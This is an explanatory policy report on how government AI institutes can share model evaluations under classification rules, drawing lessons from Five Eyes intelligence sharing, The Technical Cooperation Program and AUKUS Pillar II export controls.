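# Allied intelligence channels and open multilateral cooperation among AI institutes

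## AI institutes, evaluations and the rules on sharing secrets

An AI institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and other governments soon followed. The institutes mainly do evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, such as breaking into a computer network or helping to make a biological weapon, and of how well its safeguards hold. Some of this testing draws on secret knowledge of weapons and attackers, which governments share only with close allies. The institutes have also promised to build a public science of evaluation with many countries, through a group of ten that they formed in 2024 (the Network). Secrecy conflicts with that promise whenever a test that many countries need depends on information that only a few of them are allowed to have.

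### The institutes and their place in government

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) described the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no power to regulate. The lack of regulatory power matters for secrecy, because an institute that cannot compel a developer to hand over a model has to accept the developer's terms. Singapore, France, Canada and the European Union had comparable bodies by then. The EU's AI Office differs from the others because it regulates the European AI market and also represents the Union among the institutes.

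The British institute grew out of a taskforce that the government announced in April 2023 and turned into the AI Safety Institute that November. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until the summer of 2026, when a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up that department. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet of 22 July, placed UK AISI and AI strategy under the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, but gave no date for the transfer. The institute's home page still describes it as part of the old department. So does the web page that carries a letter from its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, posted on 30 November. But the Cabinet Office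 announced the institute's new vice-chair in September, in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), so most likely the transfer has happened and the website is out of date.

The American body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency within the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI). FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* described that change as a pivot away from "safety". By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The newest name probably follows from an executive order of 29 September 2026. The Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super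 Intelligence Force'* reports that the order adopted "super intelligence" as the term for artificial intelligence. "US CAISI" below means the same body under all three names.

NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* limits the evaluations the center leads to unclassified ones. The center negotiates voluntary agreements with developers and works on test methods with the Defense and Energy departments and the intelligence agencies, which can handle classified work. The same page gives it the job of guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, an unusual duty for a body that is also supposed to do joint science with them.

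It is unclear how firmly the Commerce Department still directs the US center. Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026), also reported that the center had no permanent leader, after one director was hired and fired within days in April and a successor lasted a few months. It put the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. UK AISI also advertises more than 100 technical staff, so the United States has much the smaller institute even though it has more secrets to share.

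Other institutes, including those of Japan, Singapore and South Korea, appear in the cases as partners. The Canadian AI Safety Institute has the same initials, CAISI, as its American counterpart.

### What an evaluation consists of

An AI evaluation has at least six parts, and a government may be free to share some but barred from sharing others. One example is a test of whether a model could help someone break into a power company's control systems.

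An evaluation starts with a description of the threat: who the attacker is, what they can already do unaided, and which step holds them back. Analysts can write a rough version from published incident reports. A more precise version may rely on intercepted messages, or on a flaw in a real product that its maker doesn't yet know about, which makes the description secret even if the rest of the evaluation is ordinary.

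Test items are tasks based on the description. Some are questions with known answers, and others are simulated networks that the model has to break into. Once items are public, they can end up in the training data for later models, and a high score may then reflect memory more than skill.

The model also needs tools, such as a command line, a means of running code, and a program that feeds results back and lets it try again. Engineers call these tools a scaffold or harness. Scores depend heavily on the harness, so two institutes that give the same model the same tasks with different tools can get different results, and neither will know why until it sees the other's set-up. But a good harness for simulated intrusion could also be developed into a tool for real intrusion.

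Testers can have different levels of access to a model. They may have only the public interface, or a version with the safeguards switched off, which shows what the model could do if someone bypassed them. Deeper access lets testers retrain the model or hold its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Nobody needs permission to test an open-weight model, because its developer has published the weights. UK AISI and US CAISI have both tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and an institute in any other country could do the same with enough computing power. The developer of a closed model decides who gets access, and permission for one institute does not extend to others.

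An institute can publish evaluation scores in bulk while withholding all the material behind them. For instance, UK AISI reported that two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Readers learn the trend without learning how to attack a network. A complete record of each attempt at a task would be far more useful to both scientists and attackers.

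The last item is the judgment drawn from the scores, which is whether the model gives the attacker in the original description help that he could not easily get elsewhere. This judgment depends on both the score and the threat description, so it can be secret even when the score is not. An institute can also share the judgment alone, telling an ally that a model is dangerous but withholding everything the ally would need to check the claim.

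### How governments mark and pass on secrets

Classified information is information that a government restricts by law to people it has vetted and who need it for their work. In the United States, the main rules come from Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009. It sets three levels (confidential, secret and top secret) according to how much damage a leak could do to national security. A reader must hold a security clearance, sign a non-disclosure agreement and need to know the specific information. Rank or clearance alone is not enough, so an officer cleared for top secret material on submarines is not entitled to see a file on pathogens. Britain also uses three levels (official, secret and top secret) and applies the same tests of clearance and need.

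American agencies mark a classified document with its level of secrecy and add a second marking to show which foreigners, if any, may read it. "NOFORN" bars release to all foreign governments and foreign nationals, including those of the closest allies. "REL TO" introduces a list of countries that may receive the document, as in "REL TO USA, AUS, CAN, GBR, NZL". A British official still needs a clearance and a need to know to read a document with that marking. Another marking, "ORCON" (originator controlled), applies even among American agencies. It means that whoever receives the document must get approval from the agency that wrote it before passing it on or reusing its contents.

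Between states, the same idea is called the third-party rule. A government that receives a partner's secret may not give it to anyone else without the partner's consent. States have a strong practical reason to comply, since one that breaks the rule can expect to receive less next time. American law reinforces the rule by presuming that unauthorised disclosure of foreign government information harms national security. But the rule is not absolute. In 2010 the English Court of Appeal ordered the British government to publish seven paragraphs based on American intelligence about the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a former Guantánamo detainee. The foreign secretary had objected that publication would damage the flow of intelligence from Washington, but the court noted that an American judge had already made similar findings public. Three years later Parliament widened the use of closed hearings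 in civil cases, partly to reassure allies.

This system is awkward for evaluations because markings spread. A new document that restates a secret takes on the marking of its source. If one paragraph of a test report draws on a "NOFORN" threat description, the whole report becomes "NOFORN", including any harmless scores. The 2009 order even allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something secret. Intelligence agencies get around this by marking each paragraph separately and writing a shorter version, below a "tearline", that a wider audience may see. An AI institute could do the same, but somebody would have to write the shorter version and the originating agency would have to agree to it.

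### Five Eyes and agreements on classified information

Five Eyes is the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It began with a secret agreement on communications intelligence (the interception and decoding of foreign messages), which British and American officials signed on 5 March 1946. The two governments published the text only in 2010. The partnership has no headquarters and no conventional founding charter.

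The 1946 agreement reversed the usual presumption against sharing secrets. The two parties were to exchange everything from intercepted traffic to methods of breaking codes, unless one asked to exclude something and the other agreed. Neither could reveal the arrangement or its products to a third party without the other's agreement. Canada, Australia and New Zealand did not sign, but under its terms the British dominions did not count as third parties. They gained fuller standing through further arrangements over the following decade.

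This habit of exchange covers intelligence. It does not oblige any of the five countries to share tests of AI models, and the ordinary markings still apply among them. It is useful to an AI institute mostly because the five already have compatible clearances, secure networks and decades of experience of who keeps a secret, all of which are hard to establish. All of the five except New Zealand also belong to the Network, so their officials take part in both groups and have to keep track of which one each piece of information came from.

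States outside Five Eyes can receive American secrets too, usually under a formal agreement on classified information. The one that the European Union and the United States signed in April 2007 is typical. It matches the two sets of markings, so that each side knows how to treat the other's documents. The recipient must then

- protect the information at least as well as the provider would;
- use it only for the purpose for which the provider released it;
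- obtain written consent before giving it to any third party;
- admit only people with the right clearance and a need to know;
- report any loss or compromise.

Such an agreement sets the terms for sharing secrets but does not oblige either side to share any. It covers only the EU's central institutions, including the European Commission, to which the AI Office belongs. A French institute would depend on France's own arrangements with Washington. Each side also needs a domestic system that can meet the agreement's conditions, and membership of the Network provides neither the agreement nor the system. Japan, which set up one of the first institutes, passed a law only in 2024 to extend security clearance to economic and technological secrets and to the company staff who handle them.

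### Three reasons for withholding

An institute may withhold part of an evaluation because a law forbids sharing it, because the institute promised a company confidentiality, or because the information is dangerous. Different parties are responsible for these restrictions, and each restriction has a different remedy, but discussions of AI secrecy often treat them as one.

State classification is the most rigid and, in principle, the most limited. Under the 2009 order, American officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. They may not classify information to restrain competition, nor may they classify basic research that has no clear relation to national security. A developer's own test result therefore does not become a state secret merely because it is alarming. Nuclear weapons are the major exception. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts data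 on their design from the moment it exists, whoever wrote it, although it remains unsettled whether that restriction could survive a full constitutional challenge when the writer is a private citizen. Only the government that classified information can declassify it.

Company confidentiality rests on contracts and trade secrets. A developer that lends an unreleased model to an institute does not want rivals to learn the model's abilities, weaknesses or launch date. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) surveyed the rules and commitments of the period and found them vague about what developers should disclose and when. Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, developers promised to share details that they could not publish with "trusted actors", including their home governments. Anthropic's policy that year divided recipients into tiers. A small group of staff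 would see an almost complete report on a model's capabilities, and other staff would see a redacted summary. The company would notify the American government if the model needed stronger protection, and would give the public a digest. This closely resembles the need-to-know principle, but it is a private policy that the company can waive with a signature.

Even with everyone's permission to publish, publication may help a wrongdoer or spoil the test. Pistillo and Stix cite a warning from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that greater transparency can create "information hazards in high-risk domains". A list of the biology questions on which a model gives dangerously good answers is a hazard even if no government has classified it and no company objects to its release. This argument is much weaker against a private exchange between institutes than against publication. A careful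 scientist in Singapore is no more likely to misuse a set of test items than one in London. Where the concern is misuse, access should depend on how well recipients can keep the material safe, rather than on nationality and clearance, as it does under classification.

Each part of an evaluation tends to meet a different obstacle.

| Part of the evaluation | Usual obstacle to sharing | What could remove it |
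|---|---|---|
| Description of the threat | State classification, where it draws on intelligence or weapons data | Consent of the originating government, or a version without the secret detail |
| Test items | Misuse, or leakage into training data | Private exchange with an institute that can store them safely |
| Tools given to the model | Misuse | Private exchange, or release of a weaker version |
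| Access to the model | The developer's terms | The developer's consent; for an open-weight model there is no obstacle |
| Scores | Company confidentiality before release; misuse, if the record is detailed | The developer's consent, or publication of totals only |
| Judgment | Whatever restricts the threat description or the scores | A bare conclusion, which the recipient cannot check |

In practice the reasons overlap, and a government can use one to deal with another. Pistillo and Stix themselves propose that institutes classify information about dangerous capabilities, or mark it "controlled", when the hazard is great enough. This would protect the information but also subject it to every rule on foreign release described above, including those unrelated to the hazard.

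Outsiders often cannot tell which reason applies. In 2026 US CAISI stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. By August members of Congress were asking why, and in November the White House did not answer specific questions from the Associated Press about the center.

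## The Technical Cooperation Program: defence science shared by five countries

Defence scientists in the Five Eyes countries use The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP) to compare their research, divide up work and hold joint trials. The program is 66 years older than the first AI institutes. Its members have long had to work out how several governments can test technology together when part of the knowledge involved is secret, a problem the institutes now face.

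### Origins

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Three weeks later President Dwight Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, issued a Declaration of Common Purpose, in which they said that "the concept of national self-sufficiency is now out of date". Canada joined them immediately afterwards, Australia in 1965 and New Zealand in 1969. According to the programme's manual, *Policies, Organisation and Procedures in The Technical Cooperation Program* (2009), the founding governments set up one committee for atomic matters and another for all other military research. The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP) grew out of the second committee and covers only conventional defence. A test of whether an AI model could help someone design a nuclear weapon would therefore need a different channel.

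The programme expanded quickly, and by 1971 it had 17 groups with a hundred panels and working groups beneath them. Late that year, the belief that it had grown too large and taken on some work of marginal value led to a complete review, and the members narrowed the programme in 1972. TTCP ran on a political declaration for 38 years, until the members signed their first formal memorandum on 24 October 1995 because American government lawyers had begun to insist on one.

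### Membership, money and secrecy

Four of the five countries signed the memorandum through their defence ministries, and New Zealand signed through its Defence Force. The countries' heads of defence research act as TTCP's "principals". They meet once a year and make nearly all collective decisions unanimously. In 2009 they had 11 groups beneath them, each responsible for a field such as sensors, land systems, or chemical, biological and radiological defence. None was devoted to AI. The groups do their scientific work through standing technical panels, which normally meet once a year, and temporary action groups that each study a single problem.

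Most cooperation under TTCP is informal. Countries look for overlaps in their national programmes, split a large task or bring their equipment to one country's test range, and then share the results. Each pays its own costs, and none has a legal duty to deliver. The members need a formal Project Arrangement when they transfer money or when one country's withdrawal would make the work fail. It is binding under international law and can involve as few as two countries, but it typically takes 9 to 18 months to prepare and approve. Lending equipment, which may include software, takes the American side another three to six months of paperwork.

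The memorandum also requires members to exchange information of roughly equal value. They balance these exchanges across the whole programme over time, so New Zealand need not match the United States in sensor research if it can contribute in another field.

Normally, only government employees and contractors working under their supervision can take part. A company or university from one of the five countries can join an activity if the representatives of all the participating countries consent, while a company from anywhere else needs the approval of all five principals. The rules for AI institutes are less clear, because the institutes belong to civilian departments. One passage of the manual allows government employees in general to take part, while another requires the representatives' consent for someone from a different department. Governments outside the five can attend workshops and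 exchange information under a confidentiality arrangement, but joint research with them requires a separate agreement outside TTCP.

Scientists may exchange information classified up to secret, or up to top secret if the country that supplies it agrees. An email system called Griffin links the five countries' secret networks. These arrangements do not oblige anybody to share. The US Department of Defense's instruction to its staff, *The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP)* (2012), kept all exchanges within national disclosure policy and let each part of the department decline any activity that did not benefit the United States. It also required officials to record both disclosures and refusals of classified information. The instruction was due to expire in August 2022 unless the department reissued it.

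Control over results depends on who produced them.

| Kind of information | Who receives it | Who can release it outside the five countries |
|---|---|---|
| Existing knowledge that a country brings to a joint activity | The countries taking part, if disclosure breaches neither company rights nor national policy | The country that supplied it |
| Results that one country produces during the activity | The countries taking part | The country that produced them |
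| Results that several countries produce together | The countries taking part | All of those countries, unanimously |
| Official TTCP publications | Normally all five | All five, unanimously |

The standard notice on a TTCP publication applies the third-party rule to research. Recipients may use the contents for defence purposes, which include national security and civil defence, and may circulate them only within their own governments and among their defence contractors. Any other use or circulation needs the written consent of all five governments. Reports can go to fewer than five countries under the marking "Eyes Only", though the manual advises against this without a compelling reason.

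The members sometimes agree to publish. One TTCP group produced GUIDEx, a handbook on designing defence experiments, and released it for unlimited distribution. Readers can learn a method from such a handbook without learning how any particular weapon or sensor performs.

### Trials of AI and autonomous systems

TTCP has tested AI mainly through "strategic challenges", large joint trials on problems that matter to all five countries. One, the Autonomy Strategic Challenge, studied how people could control several kinds of autonomous vehicle at once. *Autonomy Strategic Challenge Achievements at Autonomous Warrior 2018* (Pongracic, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2019) is a set of unclassified slides on the challenge, presented at an Australian symposium.

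The Contested Urban Environment trials tested experimental equipment in real cities, where tall buildings block radio signals and crowds fill the streets. They took place in Adelaide in November 2017, Montreal in September 2018, New York in July 2019, and Portsmouth in 2021, a year later than planned. For Portsmouth, the organisers wrote scenarios of city operations against a range of potential enemies, according to ASDNews' *UK Hosts International Military Urban Exercise* (2021).

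More than 150 scientists and 80 Canadian soldiers tested over 50 technologies in Montreal. Britain brought SAPIENT, a set of sensors that automatically select what to watch and alert soldiers only to unusual activity. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory developed it with industry over five years, and company scientists took part in the trial, according to the UK government's *Streets ahead*.

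The most relevant test here was whether equipment from different countries would work together. Canada had first built its reasoning program, WISDOM, to monitor ships. In Montreal the program took in data from sensors on Canadian soldiers' vests and from SAPIENT units on the ground. It also received tracks that Canadian aircraft had recorded and an Australian system had processed. All of this data used an open American standard for sensor messages, and the resulting alerts went to the operations centre and to soldiers on the street. The host's own account, Defence Research and Development Canada's *Contested Urban Environment 2018* (2018), rated the result "excellent" but included no error rates or response times.

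The New York test covered 40 projects in a disused part of a subway station, a federal office building and a cordoned-off section of lower Manhattan. In *Multinational partners find New York ideal to test urban warfare technologies*, published on the US Army's website, Rider (2019) reported that rooftop sensors for spotting small drones overheated above 90°F, and that buildings disrupted sensors and satellite navigation more than the engineers had expected.

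One New York project was a robot that could enter and map an unknown building and show a soldier outside what it found. The American team supplied the robot and an augmented-reality headset, and the Australian team supplied a glove and software that recognised the wearer's gestures. The soldier could control the system with only hand gestures and head movements, according to the Army Research Laboratory's *Researchers join forces; experiment with latest technologies to support future military operations* (2019). The teams combined their equipment in a couple of days, but they had worked together online for more than a year before they met, so much of the joint work was done before the trial began.

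The AI Strategic Challenge was closer to the work of an AI institute. The Australian Department of Defence (2024) reported that more than 150 defence scientists from the five countries met at Jervis Bay in New South Wales for experiments in five areas of AI. These included systems for identifying objects near the front line, systems for sharing military resources, aids to soldiers on foot, and adversarial AI, the study of how an opponent might deceive or disrupt an AI system. The director of experimentation, Chris Shanahan, said the aim was to put the systems under stress in realistic missions and find their strengths and weaknesses. The department's article doesn't name the systems or report which ones failed, so outsiders can learn what kinds of test the five countries consider worth running together, but not how far to trust the technology.

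### What an AI institute could take from TTCP

Researchers were considering how such partnerships should handle AI before the institutes existed. *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, discusses how to modernise defence science partnerships for military AI. Testing a commercial model for dangerous capabilities is a different task, so TTCP's value as a precedent for it has to be inferred from the programme's rules and record.

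TTCP is most promising for sharing descriptions of threats, the part of an evaluation that state secrecy most often blocks. Its group on chemical, biological and radiological defence already brings together government scientists who know these weapons. The group's sample terms of reference, printed in the manual, cover materials that terrorists might use as well as those of national armies. These scientists have a secure channel and have long exchanged information. They could write one secret account of where an amateur bioweapon maker usually gets stuck, and each country's AI institute could base its tests on it, provided its testers had the necessary clearances.

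Common test methods, which the manual lists among TTCP's means of cooperation, are a second attraction. The sensor standard in Montreal shows how useful a shared technical interface can be. AI institutes have a similar need, because evaluation scores vary with the harness. A standard way of connecting models, tools and tasks would make two institutes' scores easier to compare, and it would be much easier to publish than the tasks themselves. GUIDEx is an encouraging precedent, since it reached readers in countries that could never have attended a TTCP panel. The Network could use an open handbook on AI testing even if the five countries kept their most sensitive tests to themselves.

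TTCP also has more continuity than some of the institutes. Its panel chairs normally serve three to five years, whereas US CAISI lost two directors within a few months in 2026. Standing panels let visiting scientists meet the same counterparts each year, and people are more willing to admit an embarrassing test result to someone they know.

The main difficulty is ownership. TTCP's members mostly share research that they did themselves or paid for, so they can decide who sees it, but the leading closed AI models belong to companies. Under TTCP's rules, a country shares its existing knowledge only if it can do so without becoming liable to the holders of proprietary rights. A British official therefore could not use the programme to pass on details of an unreleased model against its developer's terms, and the five governments would still need the developer's permission. Open-weight models would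 avoid this problem, so joint testing could sensibly begin with them.

TTCP's restrictions on use would cause trouble even if the developer cooperated. An AI institute often wants to tell a developer what it found, so that the company can repair a safeguard before release. If the finding appeared in a TTCP report with the standard notice, the institute would need written agreement from all five governments before showing it to a developer that was not one of its country's defence contractors. The countries could write a more permissive notice for AI work, but they would have to do so before the first test, because a request for five signatures in the week before a model's release would probably come too late.

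TTCP's formal procedures are also slow by the standards of AI. Open models are only four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, so by the time the countries approved a Project Arrangement to study a closed model, an open model could already have caught up with it. The delay mainly affects projects that need shared money or binding commitments. Panels can exchange reports under their existing terms of reference, and groups can start new work before the principals' annual meeting. A country could therefore warn the other four about a model without waiting a year, though it might have to wait several months to lend them its test software.

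Closed membership is harder to get around. TTCP has admitted no new country since 1969. Six of the Network's ten members, including Japan and Singapore, are outside it, while New Zealand is in TTCP but not in the Network. If the institutes moved their best work into TTCP, those six would lose access to it for reasons unrelated to their scientific ability or care with dangerous material. In practice, participation may be less restricted than the rules imply. In the Canadian Armed Forces' *Science, Tech and Soldiers in Urban Environments*, the director of the Montreal trial named "the NATO Nations" as main partners alongside the five. It is unclear what they did there, and the Canadian and British defence organisations mentioned only the five in their accounts of the trial.

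Some defence research on AI has moved into groups smaller than TTCP. In September 2024 the UK government announced an agreement for the British, American and Canadian defence research agencies to work together on AI and cyber security and avoid duplicating one another's programmes. TTCP already had the same purpose, and its memorandum allows projects among as few as two members. The three governments still chose a separate agreement, which suggests that members of a long-standing forum with compatible clearances do not automatically bring new AI work to it.

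## AUKUS Pillar II: military AI shared by three countries

Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced the AUKUS security pact in September 2021. Pillar I will supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, and Pillar II covers joint work on other advanced military technology, including AI. The three countries already compared defence research through The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), but Pillar II aimed to go further by putting shared technology into service with their armed forces. Their leaders had promised to share technical material, but the United States had to change its law before companies and scientists could do so routinely.

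The leaders began with four fields: cyber capabilities, AI, quantum technologies and undersea systems. In April 2022 they added others, including hypersonic weapons and defences against them, according to Security and Defence PLuS's *The Challenges to Making AUKUS Work* (2022). The governments divided the work among groups of officials and scientists, one of which covered AI and autonomy. Its early task was to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems and make them harder for an enemy to disrupt. CSIS's *AUKUS Pillar Two*, a 2023 brief from an American think tank, criticised the governments for releasing little about Pillar II beyond lists of topics and the names of working groups. Most of what outsiders know about the AI group comes from announcements of its trials.

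### The AI trials

The partners held their first AI trial in April 2023 at Upavon, an airfield in southern England. Drones and ground vehicles from the three countries worked as a coordinated swarm to find and track military targets. The equipment included a Blue Bear Ghost drone, a Viking robotic ground vehicle, a Challenger 2 tank and an OT-90, an armoured carrier from the former Eastern Bloc (Savage, 2023). The organisers had hired a self-propelled gun commercially. The older vehicles were probably there as targets.

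A model that learns to recognise vehicles from labelled examples can easily miss a type missing from those examples. At Upavon the teams retrained models while the aircraft were in flight, aiming to improve recognition of known targets and add newly discovered ones, Forces News reported. The three countries also exchanged models, according to Defence Connect's *UK hosts first AUKUS AI and autonomy trial*. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners demonstrate advanced capabilities AI trial* (2023) described the event as the first use of jointly developed AI on the partners' autonomous systems for a surveillance mission.

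Giving an ally a model to run and retrain is a deep form of sharing. The governments could do this at Upavon presumably because they had built or commissioned the models themselves. They announced several "world firsts" but did not say how many targets the swarm missed or how much the retraining helped.

The second trial, Trusted Operation of Robotic Vehicles in a Contested Environment (TORVICE), ran from 4 September to 5 October 2023 at the Cultana Training Area in South Australia. Britain sent two Viking vehicles, and the United States sent a Jeep and two Ford Raptor pickup trucks fitted with a US Army autonomy system. Australia supplied the electromagnetic interference, a British defence laboratory spokesperson told Janes (2024). The trial tested whether the vehicles could complete their missions and stay connected to their network under attack.

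TORVICE resembled an AI evaluation more than Upavon did. The UK government's *AUKUS trial advances AI and autonomy collaboration* described the trial's aim as finding and fixing weaknesses in robotic vehicles and their sensors. The country that created the interference had not supplied the vehicles, which is a sensible way to divide a test between allies because a team is less likely to be lenient with someone else's system. The governments announced the trial four months after it ended but did not publish a list of the weaknesses, which would have been useful to an enemy.

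In December 2023 the three defence ministers announced that they would integrate resilient and autonomous AI into national programmes in 2024 (Australian Department of Defence, 2024). The partners demonstrated this technology in a further trial linked to Project Convergence Capstone 4, an experiment that the US Army led in early 2024. A team retrained the AI and integrated it on the platforms. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory announced the results in August, according to Janes' *AUKUS partners conduct AI-enabled UAV trials*. The laboratory claimed "significant improvements" since the Upavon trial and said that the technology would go onto national platforms "once proven". At least some of the technology was therefore still on trial eight months after the ministers' announcement. This appears to be the latest Pillar II trial devoted to AI that the partners have publicised.

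### The American arms export rules

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) restrict exports of military equipment on a list kept by the US State Department. They also restrict technical data, such as designs and operating instructions, and "defence services", which include expert help with the equipment. An American engineer may need permission to email a drawing to a British colleague or explain it over the phone.

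The AUKUS announcement did not change these rules. The trials could still go ahead because the State Department grants licences for particular transfers, and ITAR exempts some transfers by or for the American government. The partners presumably used one of these routes at Upavon. But a licence covers only specified items and recipients, so a large project with many companies may need repeated approvals.

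Congress created a way around this in the annual defence act of December 2023. It told the State Department to exempt much of the arms trade with Australia and Britain once the department certified that their export controls were comparable to American ones. Harris (2024) reported in *When will AUKUS allies receive US export control exemptions?* that in April 2024 the department updated Congress on its efforts but did not yet certify either country. Australia had meanwhile tightened its own law, making it an offence in some cases to pass controlled technology to foreigners even inside Australia. The American exemption took effect on 1 September 2024, almost three years after the leaders announced the pact.

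### How the exemption works

The State Department revised the exemption in December 2025. Under the final rule, the US State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), an exporter needs no licence for a transfer that meets five conditions:

- It takes place within the territory of the three countries.
- Every party is a national government department, an American person or company registered with the State Department's arms trade office, or an "Authorized User".
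- The item is not on the Excluded Technology List.
- Its value is below the level at which the department must notify Congress, and it does not involve making major military equipment abroad.
- The exporter tells the recipients that American export law still applies.

Authorised users are British and Australian companies and other bodies outside national government. To become one, an organisation signs compliance terms and passes vetting by its own government and the State Department. More than 700 had enrolled by December 2025. If any party to a transaction is not eligible, the exemption does not apply and the exporter needs a licence or another authorisation. The final rule made explicit that national departments in Britain and Australia no longer have to appear on the list of users.

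The exemption can cover classified items, but the parties must also follow their governments' ordinary security rules. Clearance and export permission are separate requirements, so a British scientist with the right clearance cannot assume that an American company may lawfully send her a file. People who hold British or Australian citizenship along with another nationality can take part if they have a secret-level clearance from one of the three governments and are in one of the three countries or serve in its armed forces, according to National Law Review's *DDTC Issues Long-Awaited Rule Implementing AUKUS*.

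The United States keeps control after the transfer. A British company needs authorisation from the State Department to send the item on to a fourth country or to export a product it made with American technical data. This requirement is much like the third-party rule on intelligence, but it also applies to unclassified material.

The Excluded Technology List removes the most sensitive items. It covers much missile technology, some devices that protect equipment from tampering, and classified electronics for intelligence work. The department also kept an entry on submersible vessels, although one company said it would disrupt both pillars of AUKUS.

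Another company asked whether the exemption would apply if Australia's defence department hired an American firm to advise on a classified intelligence system and the firm worked only from secret documents that the Australians supplied. The State Department answered that the exemption does not cover classified services of this kind, even when they involve no American hardware or data, because the department also wants to control the use of American expertise. It added that reading classified information does not by itself make the adviser's service classified. A company therefore has to examine the nature of its advice as well as the source of its documents.

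### What users say about it

The State Department checked three months of licence requests for Australia and Britain against the list and found that it would have ruled out about 18% of them. The department processed those requests in 16.6 days on average. These figures are encouraging, but they cover only work that companies chose to propose, and they count a routine spare part the same as a new sonar design. Pillar II is meant to focus on advanced technology, so the list probably affects it more than it affects ordinary arms trade.

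Companies have been less positive. Some told the department that enrolment was slow, burdensome and inconsistent between countries. Fred Thomas, a British member of Parliament on the Defence Committee, said in September 2025 that industry had told him, "There may be an approved list, but we still cannot really do anything." Export Compliance Daily's *AUKUS ITAR Reform May Be Losing Momentum, UK Parliament Hears* (2025) contrasted this with British defence officials' pride in the same reforms. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) noted that the final rule that December did not shorten the list of exclusions.

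The governments have since conceded that the list is too long. In May 2026 the three defence ministers promised "expeditious and practical steps" to narrow it, according to the US Department of War's *Joint Statement, AUKUS Defense Ministers' Meeting*. In September the State Department removed some undersea drones from ITAR. Mondaq's *State Department Issues Two New Rules Amending The ITAR* explains that drones of up to 8,000 pounds generally stay under the old controls only if their autonomous navigation goes beyond basic functions such as following set waypoints and avoiding collisions. The department also plans to review its rules on autonomous capabilities.

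The department finished a 90-day overhaul of ITAR in October and expects to introduce a general licence that would pre-approve specified items for a small group of trusted governments, according to ExecutiveGov's *ITAR Sprint Advances General License, Faster Reviews*. It would also aim to decide licence applications within 50 days where practicable. These plans could help British and Australian users, but the department had not finished publishing the rules as of November.

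### Lessons for sharing evaluations

ITAR does not normally cover a commercial chatbot, although the United States put export controls on AI models in June 2026. ITAR would matter to an AI institute whose tests contained American technical data about a weapon. If an American contractor wrote test items on missile guidance from controlled designs, it would probably need a licence to send them to UK AISI because of the exclusion for missile technology. This would be so even if the items were unclassified, and even though UK AISI is an eligible recipient as part of a national department. A British university helping with the test would face a separate obstacle if it were not an authorised user. After receiving the items, UK AISI could not pass them to Japan's institute without American permission.

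The exemption shows that countries need more than a political promise to share technical data. Three heads of government supported Pillar II, and the countries had been close allies for decades, yet they still needed an act of Congress, changes to export controls and a register of approved organisations. AI institutes have much less political weight, and less time because open models catch up with closed ones quickly. An agreement on sharing evaluations would be more useful if it settled in advance which institutes and contractors could receive each kind of material, and who could approve exceptions.

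Under Pillar II, each of the three governments keeps its own list of exclusions, and the State Department expects that differences in national law will prevent the lists from ever matching perfectly. A team that works under all three has to check the same file against each list. AI institutes could avoid some of this trouble by agreeing on one short list before they begin.

### Pillar II after the Pentagon's review

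In June 2025, the Pentagon began reviewing whether AUKUS suited the Trump administration's priorities. The review ended in December, and President Trump ordered officials to go "full steam ahead" on the submarines. He was less clear about the rest of the pact. *Is AUKUS Pillar II a solution in need of a problem?* (2026), a podcast from the Australian research centre USSC, noted in February that there was comparatively little information on how the review had treated Pillar II.

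Abraham Denmark, who helped establish AUKUS in the Biden administration, and Charles Edel had already called Pillar II's priorities "too broad and unfocused" in a report that The Strategist's *If AUKUS Pillar Two isn’t focused* (2025) endorsed. Witnesses before the British Defence Committee also complained that Pillar II had no clear measure of success, whereas the submarine programme had concrete milestones, according to a summary by Beyond the Vote (2025). The House of Commons Defence Committee's *8th Report* (April 2026) was harsher, finding that Pillar II had "so far failed to deliver on its promise", as reported in GB News' *Aukus submarine deal under threat due to UK's 'dwindling political leadership'*.

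A month later the ministers announced Pillar II's first "signature project", which is on undersea drones. The three countries will develop sensors, weapons and other payloads for one another's vehicles, with the first deliveries due in 2027. Britain is contributing more than £150 million, its defence secretary said in the Australian Department of Defence's *Opening remarks AUKUS Defence Ministers' Meeting, Singapore* (2026). The partners will start with national payloads that fit all three fleets and design joint ones later, according to ExecutiveGov's *AUKUS Partners Advance Submarine Program, Launch First Pillar II Signature Project*. This approach is modest but practical, because each country can contribute something it already controls while all three agree on common standards.

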